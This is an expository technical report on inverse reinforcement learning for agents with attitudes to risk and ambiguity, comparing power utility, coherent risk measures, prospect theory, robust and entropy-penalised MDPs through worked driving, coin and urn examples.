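# Inferring rewards and attitudes to uncertainty from the behaviour of risk-sensitive and robust agents

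## What is inferred, and the ideas it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, wants from what it does. A learner, which may be an algorithm or an analyst, watches the agent act and looks for a reward that would explain its choices. The reward assigns a number to each situation and action. Most methods assume that the agent cares only about average outcomes. Many agents care about more than the average, and a smaller body of work tries to infer their attitude to uncertainty along with their reward.

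A driver keeps a long gap behind an unpredictable car. Closing the gap would save time worth 10 units to the driver, but it would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, which would be a loss of 500 units. The average gain from closing the gap is therefore 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 units. The driver still hangs back, out of caution, treating the chance of a collision as if it were 1 in 40. An observer who knows the odds but assumes that drivers maximise their average gain has to explain the gap by the driver's preferences instead. Either the driver values the time saved at half a unit at most, or the driver dislikes being near other cars by at least 9.5 units.

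Both conclusions lead to bad predictions. Suppose that on an empty road the driver could safely save the same amount of time by using 1 unit of fuel. An observer who concluded that the driver cares little about time would expect the driver to go slowly, but the driver speeds up. An observer who concluded that the driver dislikes being close to the car ahead would predict this correctly, but would make a mistake when the lead car can never brake hard. This observer would predict at most a weak preference for closing the gap, although the driver would gain the full 10 units by doing so.

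The numbers are invented, but the situation is close to a real experiment. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. The participants' driving styles ranged from very cautious to roughly indifferent to risk.

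### States, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state *s* and picks an action *a*. The next state *s′* then comes up with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent collects a reward *r*(*s*, *a*). Some authors work with costs, which are negative rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: in its simple form it gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards along one course of events:

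*G* = *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It is optional when the process stops after a fixed number of steps. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, each policy has a distribution of returns. A risk-neutral agent compares policies only by their expected return, E[*G*], and picks the one with the highest.

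Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from an agent's behaviour. Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal actions, and economists took up related questions in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). The standard reference in machine learning is Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms, two for a learner who knows the agent's entire policy and one for a learner who has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

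Researchers infer the reward rather than copy the policy because a copied policy is good only for the circumstances in which the learner saw it. A reward should also support predictions after the circumstances change. Economists want such predictions when a government changes a public policy, and engineers want them when a robot moves to a new building.

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how the agent chooses. In some models the agent chooses perfectly, and in others it falls short of the best by a bounded amount. A popular alternative is softmax choice, in which the agent takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so bad actions are rare but possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) review these models in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* and find that each assumes risk neutrality.

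### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when an agent is risk-neutral, its behaviour does not determine its reward. According to Cao and colleagues, Russell had already noticed this. If the reward is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Less trivially, adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the ranking of policies.

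A third change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the agent's reward whenever it moves from *s* to *s′*, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. These additions cancel from one step to the next, since the first step contributes +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second, after discounting, contributes −γΦ(*s*₁). In the long run only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state. So a driver who gets one large reward for reaching the exit will drive in the same way as a driver who gets suitably chosen small rewards for each kilometre of progress. Ng and two co-workers proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every MDP. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to a full list of the changes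 that leave behaviour the same.

For one kind of softmax agent, Cao and colleagues count exactly how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward consists of *nk* numbers. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The *n* missing numbers correspond to the values of the states, roughly the return that the agent expects from each state onwards. The learner can choose any values for the states, and exactly one reward is consistent with both that choice and the observed policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, perfect knowledge of the policy supplies 300 of the 400 numbers needed to determine the reward.

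Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Researchers in this field therefore usually call a reward identifiable if the behaviour determines it up to harmless changes, such as changes of scale.

Which changes are harmless depends on the agent, however. Adding the same amount to every return does not affect an agent that compares mean returns, but it can affect one whose caution varies with what it already has, since a person who turns down a gamble when poor may accept it when rich. The familiar list of harmless changes therefore needs rechecking for each model of a cautious agent.

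### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes (as in roulette), from ambiguity, where it does not (as with a new competitor's plans).

A utility function *U*, applied to the whole return *G*, can describe an agent's attitude to risk. The agent then maximises E[*U*(*G*)], as in Lazzati and Metelli's model. If *U* is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If *U* flattens out as returns grow, very good returns count for less than they would in a plain average, and the agent avoids gambles. If *U* steepens, the agent seeks them. A risk measure can also describe the attitude. It is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number, and the risk-neutral choice is the expected cost.

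Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the utility function has no effect when transitions are deterministic. Each course of action then leads to one certain return, and any increasing function *U* ranks certain returns in the same order. The empty road is so informative about the driver because nothing there is uncertain, so caution has no effect and the choice of speed reflects the reward alone.

The classic case for treating ambiguity separately comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, but the chooser doesn't know the mix in the other. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) describes two bets. In the first, the chooser picks an urn to draw from and gets $100 for a red ball and nothing for a black one. The chooser then picks an urn again, this time with $100 for black and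 nothing for red. Most people pick the known urn both times.

No single probability fits both choices. Let *q* be the chance that the chooser assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when red pays means *q* < 0.5, and preferring it when black pays means 1 − *q* < 0.5, so *q* > 0.5. A curved utility function can't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two prizes and the chooser wants the better chance of $100.

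To rule out confusion as the explanation for these choices, Ellsberg posed them as hypothetical and let people reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the standard axioms of rational choice, but Leonard Savage, who formulated those axioms, broke them and stood by his answers. A minority of people preferred the unknown urn both times, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable.

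Ellsberg observed that many people in such situations choose as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest. Someone who thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, and who judges each bet by its worst case, values a bet on either colour at $30, compared with $50 for the known urn. A robust agent reasons the same way about a whole MDP. It considers a set of possible transition probabilities and picks the policy with the best worst case.

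If the observed agent is averse to ambiguity, as in the urn example, there may be no single set of beliefs under which its choices appear to maximise an average. Singh and colleagues expect aversion to both risk and ambiguity in driving, where outcomes can be very harmful and drivers don't know the true probabilities, such as the chance that the car in front will brake.

### The planner as a second unknown

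An agent's behaviour depends on its reward function and its planner, which maps a reward function to a policy. Caution, carelessness, bias and error all belong to the planner. If *R* is the reward function and *P* the planner, the learner observes only the policy *P*(*R*).

Skalse and colleagues describe an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as one that inverts a model of the expert's planning. The learner must therefore assume a planner before it can infer anything, and the usual choice is a risk-neutral one. If the agent actually chooses differently from the assumed planner, the model is misspecified. The algorithm may still return a reward, but that reward will reflect the error, as when the long gap was mistaken for a distaste for other cars.

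Lazzati and Metelli address this by representing the task with the reward and the attitude to risk with a separate object. One practical benefit is that a company that builds self-driving cars could learn from a customer's driving how much the customer values time, without also copying a reckless attitude to collisions. It could not do this if one number represented both the task and the attitude to risk.

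A no-free-lunch theorem rules out recovering both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, so leaving the planner completely open does not solve the problem. For example, the driver's long gap could come from a cautious planner with time worth 10 units or from a risk-neutral planner with time worth 0.4.

### Cautious agents and cautious learners

This report concerns observed agents that have an attitude to uncertainty, but "risk-sensitive" and "robust" inverse reinforcement learning can also refer to methods in which the learner guards against its own errors. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a probability distribution over the rewards that the demonstrations leave open. They then choose a policy that balances average performance over those rewards against the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the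 worst fraction of cases, and they state that they do not try to match the demonstrator's sensitivity to risk. In Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot estimates for each state how much its current policy could lose in a bad case. It requests a demonstration where that estimate is highest and stops once the estimate is below a threshold in every state. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner whose environment responds differently from the demonstrator's, as when one car learns from recordings of another with different handling, and make its policy robust to that difference. Methods of this kind can account for uncertainty about what a driver wants without detecting that the driver is reckless.

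### Three versions of the task

Lazzati and Metelli separate three problems by what the learner knows at the start. In the driving example, *t* is the value of the time saved and *w* is the chance of a collision that the driver acts on, which may differ from the true chance. The driver keeps the long gap when *t* − 500*w* is zero or less.

| The learner knows | The learner infers | What the long gap shows |
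|---|---|---|
| the reward (*t* = 10) | the attitude | *w* is at least 1 in 50 |
| the attitude (*w* = 1 in 40) | the reward | *t* is at most 12.5 |
| neither | both | *t* is at most 500*w* |

Inferring the attitude from a known reward suits experiments where the researcher sets the payoffs, such as games for money. Inferring the reward from a known attitude includes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes risk neutrality (*w* = 1 in 1,000 for this driver). Lazzati and Metelli call the joint problem the most interesting and challenging of the three because it makes the fewest assumptions. They work on the version with a known reward partly as a step towards it.

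Every row of the table ends in a range. This range is called the feasible set, and it contains all the rewards or attitudes under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. In the joint problem, the feasible set is a region of reward-attitude pairs, including the one that describes the risk-neutral driver who hardly values time.

A second observation can narrow the possible explanations. If the same driver uses 1 extra unit of fuel to save the same time on the empty road, *t* must be at least 1. Together with the long gap, this means *w* is at least 1 in 500, twice the true chance of a collision, which rules out the risk-neutral explanation. This conclusion holds only if the learner can also rule out that the driver dislikes being close to other cars or is mistaken about how often they brake.

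## Choosing a model of how the agent treats uncertainty

In the driving example, one number represented the driver's whole attitude to uncertainty, namely the chance of a collision that the driver acts on. To predict behaviour in other situations, a learner needs a fuller description of the planner. A forward equation provides this by mapping a reward to a policy, with a few parameters to estimate from the data. Several such equations are in use, and they can make the same prediction for one choice but different predictions for another.

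These models can be compared on a small example, in which an agent chooses between a sure reward of 4 and a fair coin toss that gives 10 or nothing. The toss is worth 5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would choose it, but this agent takes the 4. The learner is given these amounts as the agent's true rewards, so it has to infer only the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

### A curved utility of the total return

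In Lazzati and Metelli's model, the agent maximises E[*U*(*G*)], and the curve *U* is unknown. Power utility, *U*(*x*) = *x*ᵃ, is a common way to reduce *U* to one parameter, where *a* = 1 means risk neutrality and a smaller *a* means more caution.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, describe two standard ways to interpret a utility function *U*. The certainty equivalent of a gamble *X* is the sure amount that has the same expected utility, *U*⁻¹(E[*U*(*X*)]). The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −*U*″(*x*)/*U*′(*x*), measures how cautious the agent is when it holds *x*. For power utility the coefficient is (1 − *a*)/*x*, so the agent becomes less cautious as *x* grows.

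The main behavioural prediction is therefore that the best action can depend on the reward already collected. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to play safe if they have earned nothing, and to gamble if they already hold €1,000. The same happens with the coin. An agent with *a* = 0.5 and nothing in hand compares √4 = 2 with ½√10 ≈ 1.58 and takes the 4. With 10 in hand, it compares √14 ≈ 3.74 with ½(√20 + √10) ≈ 3.82 and tosses the coin.

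A policy that depends only on the current state cannot produce this behaviour. To compute the best policy, the modeller adds the running total *y* to the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is *U*(*y*). Ordinary planning methods then work on the pairs (*s*, *y*), though the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A learner therefore cannot conclude that an agent is careless just because it acts differently on two visits to the same state.

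### Coherent risk measures

Singh and colleagues model people with coherent risk measures instead. For uncertain costs *Z* and *Z′*, a coherent risk measure ρ obeys four axioms, which Artzner and co-workers proposed in 1999:

- Monotonicity: if *Z* is at most *Z′* in every outcome, then ρ(*Z*) ≤ ρ(*Z′*).
- Translation invariance: ρ(*Z* + *c*) = ρ(*Z*) + *c*, so a certain extra cost adds exactly its own amount.
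- Positive homogeneity: ρ(*kZ*) = *k*ρ(*Z*) for any *k* ≥ 0, so doubling the stakes doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(*Z* + *Z′*) ≤ ρ(*Z*) + ρ(*Z′*), so pooling two risks never makes matters worse.

The expected cost satisfies all four, but the variance does not, because adding the same cost to every outcome leaves it unchanged and doubling every cost multiplies it by four.

The representation theorem gives these axioms a concrete meaning. When there are finitely many outcomes, ρ is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set 𝒬 of probability distributions such that

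ρ(*Z*) = max over *q* in 𝒬 of E_*q*[*Z*].

A coherent agent therefore judges each option by its worst average over a fixed set of distributions, called the risk envelope. It is easy to check that any such set gives a coherent measure. Subadditivity, for instance, holds because the average of *Z* + *Z′* under any single *q* is at most the worst average of *Z* plus the worst average of *Z′*. The converse, that every coherent measure has such a set, comes from convex duality. For returns, where more is better, the worst average is the minimum rather than the maximum.

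The envelope for CVaR contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/λ times its probability under the true distribution *p*, where λ is the fraction of outcomes that the agent averages over. When λ = 1, the envelope contains only *p*, and the agent is risk-neutral. As λ approaches 0, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome. The cautious driver, who treated a 1 in 1,000 chance as 1 in 40, behaves like a CVaR agent with λ = 0.04.

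For the coin, when λ is above one half, the probability of getting nothing can rise from 0.5 to 0.5/λ. This makes the coin worth 10(1 − 0.5/λ), or 4 when λ = 5/6. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) uses a broader family, weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. An agent that gives some weight to the plain average and some to a CVaR guards against bad outcomes but still values good ones.

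Positive homogeneity and translation invariance strongly restrict an agent's choices. Under positive homogeneity, an agent that prefers a sure 4 to the coin for 10 must also prefer a sure 400 to a coin for 1,000, so the model cannot describe someone who gambles for pennies but never for a month's salary. Under translation invariance, money the agent already has makes no difference to either choice.

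Coherent measures are also very sensitive to rare disasters. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) proves this for a large class that includes CVaR. If, with small probability ε, a cost κ replaces the original cost, the new risk is at least (1 − ε) times the old risk plus εκ. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 billion therefore adds about 10,000 or more to the risk, but it barely changes Value-at-Risk, the cost that the agent exceeds only with some set probability. Some authors consider this sensitivity a virtue, but it means that a learner's prediction about a dangerous situation can depend heavily on a tail probability that nobody has measured well.

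### Caution about the whole course or about each step

Over several steps, an agent can apply CVaR to the total return or separately at each step, and the two lead to different behaviour. For example, suppose an agent with λ = 5/6 tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the agent gets nothing. If it lands heads, the agent can take a sure 3 or toss a second coin for 10 or nothing.

Before the first toss, an agent that applies CVaR to the total return prefers the plan of taking the 3, because the worst five-sixths of outcomes average 1.2 under that plan and 1.0 under the plan of tossing again. But once the first coin has landed heads, the second toss is worth 4 to the agent, so it abandons its plan and tosses, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

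Andrzej Ruszczyński's remedy is to apply the risk measure one step at a time:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ ρ(*V*(*s′*)) },

where ρ now turns the uncertain value of the next state into a single worth. As Cheng and colleagues explain, this equation has a unique solution, and the best policy depends only on the current state. In the example, the agent values the second coin at 4 throughout. Before the first toss it values the plan of tossing again at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the plan of taking the 3 at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so it plans to toss and keeps to its plan.

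A drawback of the step-by-step agent is that the value it gives a gamble depends on when it learns the result. For example, it values a bet that pays 10 if two successive coin flips both land heads at 1.6, but it values a single draw with the same 1 in 4 chance of 10 at only 1.0. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the plain average and the worst possible outcome avoid this problem.

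An agent's keeping to its plan is weak evidence for the step-by-step model, because whether a plan counts as consistent depends on the attitudes that the learner ascribes to the agent at later dates. Shapiro and Li show that, for any plan that no other plan beats uniformly, one can construct later attitudes under which the agent would stick to it. With these attitudes, the agent attends at each stage to the events in which its plan does no worse than the alternative. Checking whether the agent keeps its plan is therefore informative only if the learner fixes the later attitudes in advance.

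### Gains and losses from a reference point

Psychologists and behavioural economists start from how people actually choose. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome *y* by how far it lies above or below a reference point *y*₀, such as the status quo. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual value function:

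- for gains, *v*(*y*) = *k*₊(*y* − *y*₀)^ζ₊
- for losses, *v*(*y*) = −*k*₋(*y*₀ − *y*)^ζ₋

A *k*₋ larger than *k*₊ means losses weigh more than equal gains. According to Ratliff and Mazumdar, experiments with one-off decisions typically find both exponents between 0 and 1, which means people are cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The full theory also distorts the probabilities, because people often give events too much or too little weight.

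What we can infer from a choice can depend on the reference point. If the agent counts from zero, the sure 4 and the 10 are both gains, *k*₊ cancels out, and taking the 4 implies an exponent ζ₊ of at most 0.76, as with power utility. If the agent already thinks of the 4 as its own, tossing the coin means either gaining 6 or losing 4. Weighing losses at least 1.5 times as much as gains is then enough to explain taking the 4, without any curvature. Turning the prizes into costs reverses the behaviour. With both exponents at 0.5, an agent that counts from zero would rather toss a coin for a loss of 10 or nothing than accept a sure loss of 4.

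In a Markov decision process, Ratliff and Mazumdar apply *v* to surprises. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the worth of taking action *a* in state *s*. It solves

E[ *v*( *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ) ] = *v*₀,

where the maximum runs over the next action *a′* and *v*₀ is a fixed acceptance level. A gain is thus an outcome better than *Q*, and a loss is a disappointment. In the simplest version, *v* multiplies gains by 1 − κ and losses by 1 + κ, with *v*₀ = 0. The worth *z* of the coin then solves (1 − κ)(10 − *z*) = (1 + κ)*z*, which gives *z* = 5(1 − κ). The agent takes the 4 when κ is at least 0.2.

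### The worst case over a set of models

For a robust agent with a set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of possible transition probabilities, its uncertainty set, for each state and action, the forward equation is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*)[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s′*)].

The parameters are the benchmark model and the size and shape of the set around it. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes sets that limit the statistical distance from the benchmark and others that limit how far the next state can shift. For the coin, only the lowest probability of winning in the agent's set matters. If that is *q*, the coin is worth 10*q*, and the agent takes the 4 when *q* is at most 0.4.

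The equation works because the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state does not limit the worst case in another. Grand-Clément (2026) describes the computational advantage of rectangular sets in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. With a rectangular set, a planner can start from any guess at *V* and apply the equation repeatedly, and each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

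Rectangularity is convenient, but it gives the agent an odd view of uncertainty. A driver may be unsure whether the driver in front is timid or reckless, but that driver's temperament will be the same at the next junction. A rectangular agent guards against a lead driver who can be timid at one junction and reckless at the next, whichever does more harm. It also gains nothing from learning which kind of driver it is following.

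Some robust agents deliberately randomise. This can happen when the worst case must be the same for all actions in a state, so that mixing the actions hedges against it. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy chooses one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A learner could easily mistake this randomness for error. If the worst case may differ for each action, as in the equation above, the agent can do equally well by always choosing the same action in a given state.

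Grand-Clément also shows that the step-by-step coherent model and the robust model coincide when the worst case may differ for each state and action. The risk envelope becomes the uncertainty set, which for CVaR contains every distribution that gives each next state at most 1/λ times its benchmark probability. A learner therefore cannot tell from behaviour in a single problem whether the agent dislikes known risks or distrusts the benchmark probabilities. CVaR of the total return also corresponds to a robust problem, but there the distortions along a whole trajectory share a single limit of 1/λ. The resulting uncertainty set is not rectangular, which explains why planning with it is hard.

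### Charging for distance from the benchmark

An uncertainty set has a hard edge: a model just inside it counts fully and a model just outside not at all. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the edge with a price. Let *q* be the benchmark distribution over next states and *v*ᵢ the value of next state *i*. The agent values its prospects at

*W* = min over *p* of { Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + θ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) }.

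The second sum is the relative entropy of *p* from *q*, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The parameter θ is the weight on this term. A high θ penalises pessimism heavily and leaves the agent close to risk-neutral.

The minimum has a closed form. Define a tilted distribution

*p*\*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ e^(−*v*ᵢ/θ) / *M*, where *M* = Σ *q*ⱼ e^(−*v*ⱼ/θ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *v*ᵢ = −θ log(*p*\*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) − θ log *M*. Putting this into the expression in braces turns it into

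θ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*p*\*ᵢ) − θ log *M*.

The first term is θ times the relative entropy of *p* from *p*\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* = *p*\*. The minimum is therefore

*W* = −θ log *M* = −θ log E_*q*[e^(−*v*/θ)].

Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, uses this to write the agent's problem as a recursion, which in the notation here is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) − γθ log E_*q*[e^(−*V*(*s′*)/θ)] }.

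For the coin at θ = 12.2, the tilted distribution lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.31, so the average payoff falls to 3.05. Adding the penalty of 0.95 for the distortion gives the coin a value of 4.

The same formula is the certainty equivalent of an agent that trusts the benchmark completely and has the exponential utility −e^(−*x*/θ). Its Arrow–Pratt coefficient is 1/θ however much it already has, so past rewards do not affect its choices. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace this older reading to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, and note that the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. For the coin, the approximation 5 − 25/(2θ) reaches 4 at θ = 12.5, close to the exact answer. In the newer reading, θ measures how much the agent fears that its model is wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues,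 2021) derives the formula from axioms about such an agent.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat both kinds of pessimism as cases of one criterion, the minimum over *p* of E_*p*[*u*] + *c*(*p*), where *u* is a utility and *c* is a penalty for using the distribution *p*. A penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives the worst case over that set, and a penalty of θ times relative entropy gives the penalised version. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends the link to sequential problems for convex risk measures, a wider class than the coherent ones. Because *u* can also be curved, an agent may have an attitude to risk, through *u*, as well as an attitude to uncertainty, through *c*. A learner that fits only one of these will attribute the other's effects to it.

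In another version of Christensen's model, the agent considers every model whose total discounted relative entropy stays below a hard limit. Christensen notes that the two versions are observationally equivalent, since for any limit, some θ produces the same behaviour.

Without discounting, applying the exponential form at every step gives the same answer as applying it once to the total return, because each logarithm cancels the exponential outside it. According to *Time-Consistent Risk Measures for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2017), no other family of measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes can be updated consistently over time. With discounting, the two approaches differ. An agent with exponential utility of its total discounted return acts after *n* steps as though its θ were θ/γⁿ, so it becomes steadily less cautious. In Christensen's recursion, θ stays fixed.

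### The sure 4 under every model

The table shows what we can infer from the choice under each model. The last column adds the observation that the same agent tosses the coin when the alternative is a sure 3.

| Model | Worth of the coin | Agent takes the sure 4 | Agent turns down a sure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power utility, exponent *a* | 10 × 0.5^(1/*a*) | *a* ≤ log 0.5 / log 0.4 ≈ 0.76 | *a* ≥ log 0.5 / log 0.3 ≈ 0.58 |
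| CVaR, fraction λ (total or step by step) | 10(1 − 0.5/λ) | λ ≤ 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | λ ≥ 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Surprises, loss weight κ | 5(1 − κ) | κ ≥ 0.2 | κ ≤ 0.4 |
| Worst case, lowest chance *q* of 10 | 10*q* | *q* ≤ 0.4 | *q* ≥ 0.3 |
| Penalised worst case, price θ | −θ log(0.5 + 0.5e^(−10/θ)) | θ ≤ 12.2 | θ ≥ 5.6 |

The first choice sets only a lower limit on the agent's caution, which could still be almost unlimited. The second choice sets an upper limit. Every row still fits both choices, so finding the right row requires observing a different kind of choice rather than estimating the parameters more precisely.

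### What speaks for each model

The last row differs from the first four when the stakes are larger. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the sure 4 and the coin, and is then offered a coin for 1,000 or nothing. In the first four rows, it values this coin at 400 if it starts with nothing. In the last row, it values the coin at 12.2 × log 2, about 8.4, and no larger prize would raise that figure.

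The economist Matthew Rabin published the general form of this objection to expected utility in 2000. Singh and colleagues summarise his calibration theorem as showing that even slight risk aversion over moderate stakes implies absurdly strong risk aversion over large ones. They treat this as a reason to prefer coherent measures to the exponential form. The objection is weaker against a power utility that starts from zero in each episode, because such an agent responds to proportions. The objection returns if *U* applies to the agent's whole wealth, because a coin flip for 10 then changes that wealth very little, and only an extremely curved *U* could explain taking the 4 instead.

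Expected utility also fits human choices poorly. Singh and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the lotteries that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, many people prefer a sure 1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. With *U*(0) = 0, the first choice requires 0.11*U*(1) > 0.10*U*(5), and the second requires the reverse inequality.

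A coherent measure can produce both choices. One such measure gives the plain average a weight of 0.3 and the average of the worst 5% a weight of 0.7. The first lottery is then worth 0.3 × 1.39 + 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.98 million, less than the sure million. In the second pair, the 10% chance is worth 0.15 million, more than the 11% chance at 0.033 million. CVaR alone cannot produce both choices at any λ, which is a good reason to fit a whole envelope, or at least a mixture, when there are enough data.

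People in experiments often gamble to avoid a sure loss, but an agent that follows a coherent, risk-averse measure never will. Prospect theory captures this behaviour best, and it has the most parameters to estimate: two exponents, two weights, a reference point that the learner cannot see and, in the full version, a distortion of the probabilities. Only the models with a set of distributions or a penalty for leaving the benchmark account for Ellsberg's urn experiments, where people avoid unknown odds whichever colour pays.

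The exponential form is the easiest to compute, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give as the main reason it is the most widely used. Step-by-step risk measures and rectangular sets are the next easiest, since their policies need no memory. A policy for the utility of the total return needs the running total, and a policy for the CVaR of the total return needs some record of the past. Ease of computation matters more in the inverse problem than in ordinary planning, because many algorithms solve the forward equation again for every candidate reward and attitude they try.

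The right balance depends on the observed agent. If it is a trading program or a robot whose designers used one of these equations, the learner should use the same equation, whether or not it fits human psychology. For people, the exponential form is reasonable if the observed and predicted stakes are all of similar size, but a learner should not use it to predict large gambles from small ones.

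## Telling caution apart from tastes and beliefs

An agent that turns down a good gamble may dislike risk. It may also distrust the odds, misjudge them or care little for the prize. Suppose that a box holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The learner knows this, but the agent hasn't seen inside. The agent can take 4 units of cash, or draw a ball and win a voucher if the ball is red. The learner values the voucher at 10 units. Four very different agents all take the cash:

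- Agent A thinks that half the balls are red, and its utility is the square root of its total return.
- Agent B thinks that anywhere from 30 to 70 balls could be red, and it plans for the worst case.
- Agent C is risk-neutral but wrongly believes that only 30 balls are red.
- Agent D is risk-neutral and thinks that half the balls are red, but it values the voucher at only 7.

### Three further choices

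The learner can change the setup in three ways. It can award the voucher for black instead of red. It can open the box and let the agent count the balls before choosing. Or it can keep the box closed and make the original offer to an agent that has already earned 10 units of cash. Each entry in the table compares the bet with the cash.

| Offer | A: square-root utility | B: worst case | C: believes 30 are red | D: voucher worth 7 |
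|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher for red | ½√10 ≈ 1.58 < √4 = 2, cash | 0.3 × 10 = 3 < 4, cash | 0.3 × 10 = 3 < 4, cash | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 < 4, cash |
| Voucher for black | 1.58 < 2, cash | 0.3 × 10 = 3 < 4, cash | 0.7 × 10 = 7 > 4, **bet** | 3.5 < 4, cash |
| Voucher for red, balls counted | 1.58 < 2, cash | 0.5 × 10 = 5 > 4, **bet** | 0.5 × 10 = 5 > 4, **bet** | 3.5 < 4, cash |
| Voucher for red, 10 already earned | ½(√20 + √10) ≈ 3.82 > √14 ≈ 3.74, **bet** | 10 + 3 < 10 + 4, cash | 10 + 3 < 10 + 4, cash | 10 + 3.5 < 10 + 4, cash |

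Only C bets on black, because an agent that underestimates the chance of red must overestimate the chance of black. B declines because its worst case is 30 winning balls whichever colour it bets on. Counting the balls removes both B's doubt and C's error, but A still dislikes the risk and D still doesn't much want the voucher.

Earlier earnings matter only to A, which switches to the bet once it has more than 2.25 units. At 2.25, the bet gives ½(√12.25 + √2.25) = 2.5 and the cash gives √6.25 = 2.5. This test works only if A adds its old earnings to the new ones. If A ignores its old earnings, it takes the cash again and looks like D.

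The only sign of D is that it never bets, but other agents may never bet either. A CVaR agent with λ = 0.75 that expects even odds values the bet at about 3.3, and an agent with exponential utility and θ = 10 values it at about 3.8. Both take the cash every time, because the colour, the count and past earnings don't affect them. A choice without uncertainty distinguishes D from the other agents. Offered 8 units of cash or the voucher itself, D takes the cash and all the others take the voucher.

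B and C also differ in how they divide a stake between the two colours. *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) uses such divided bets to measure how much doubt an agent has. The bets pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so the curvature of the agent's utility function doesn't affect the measurement.

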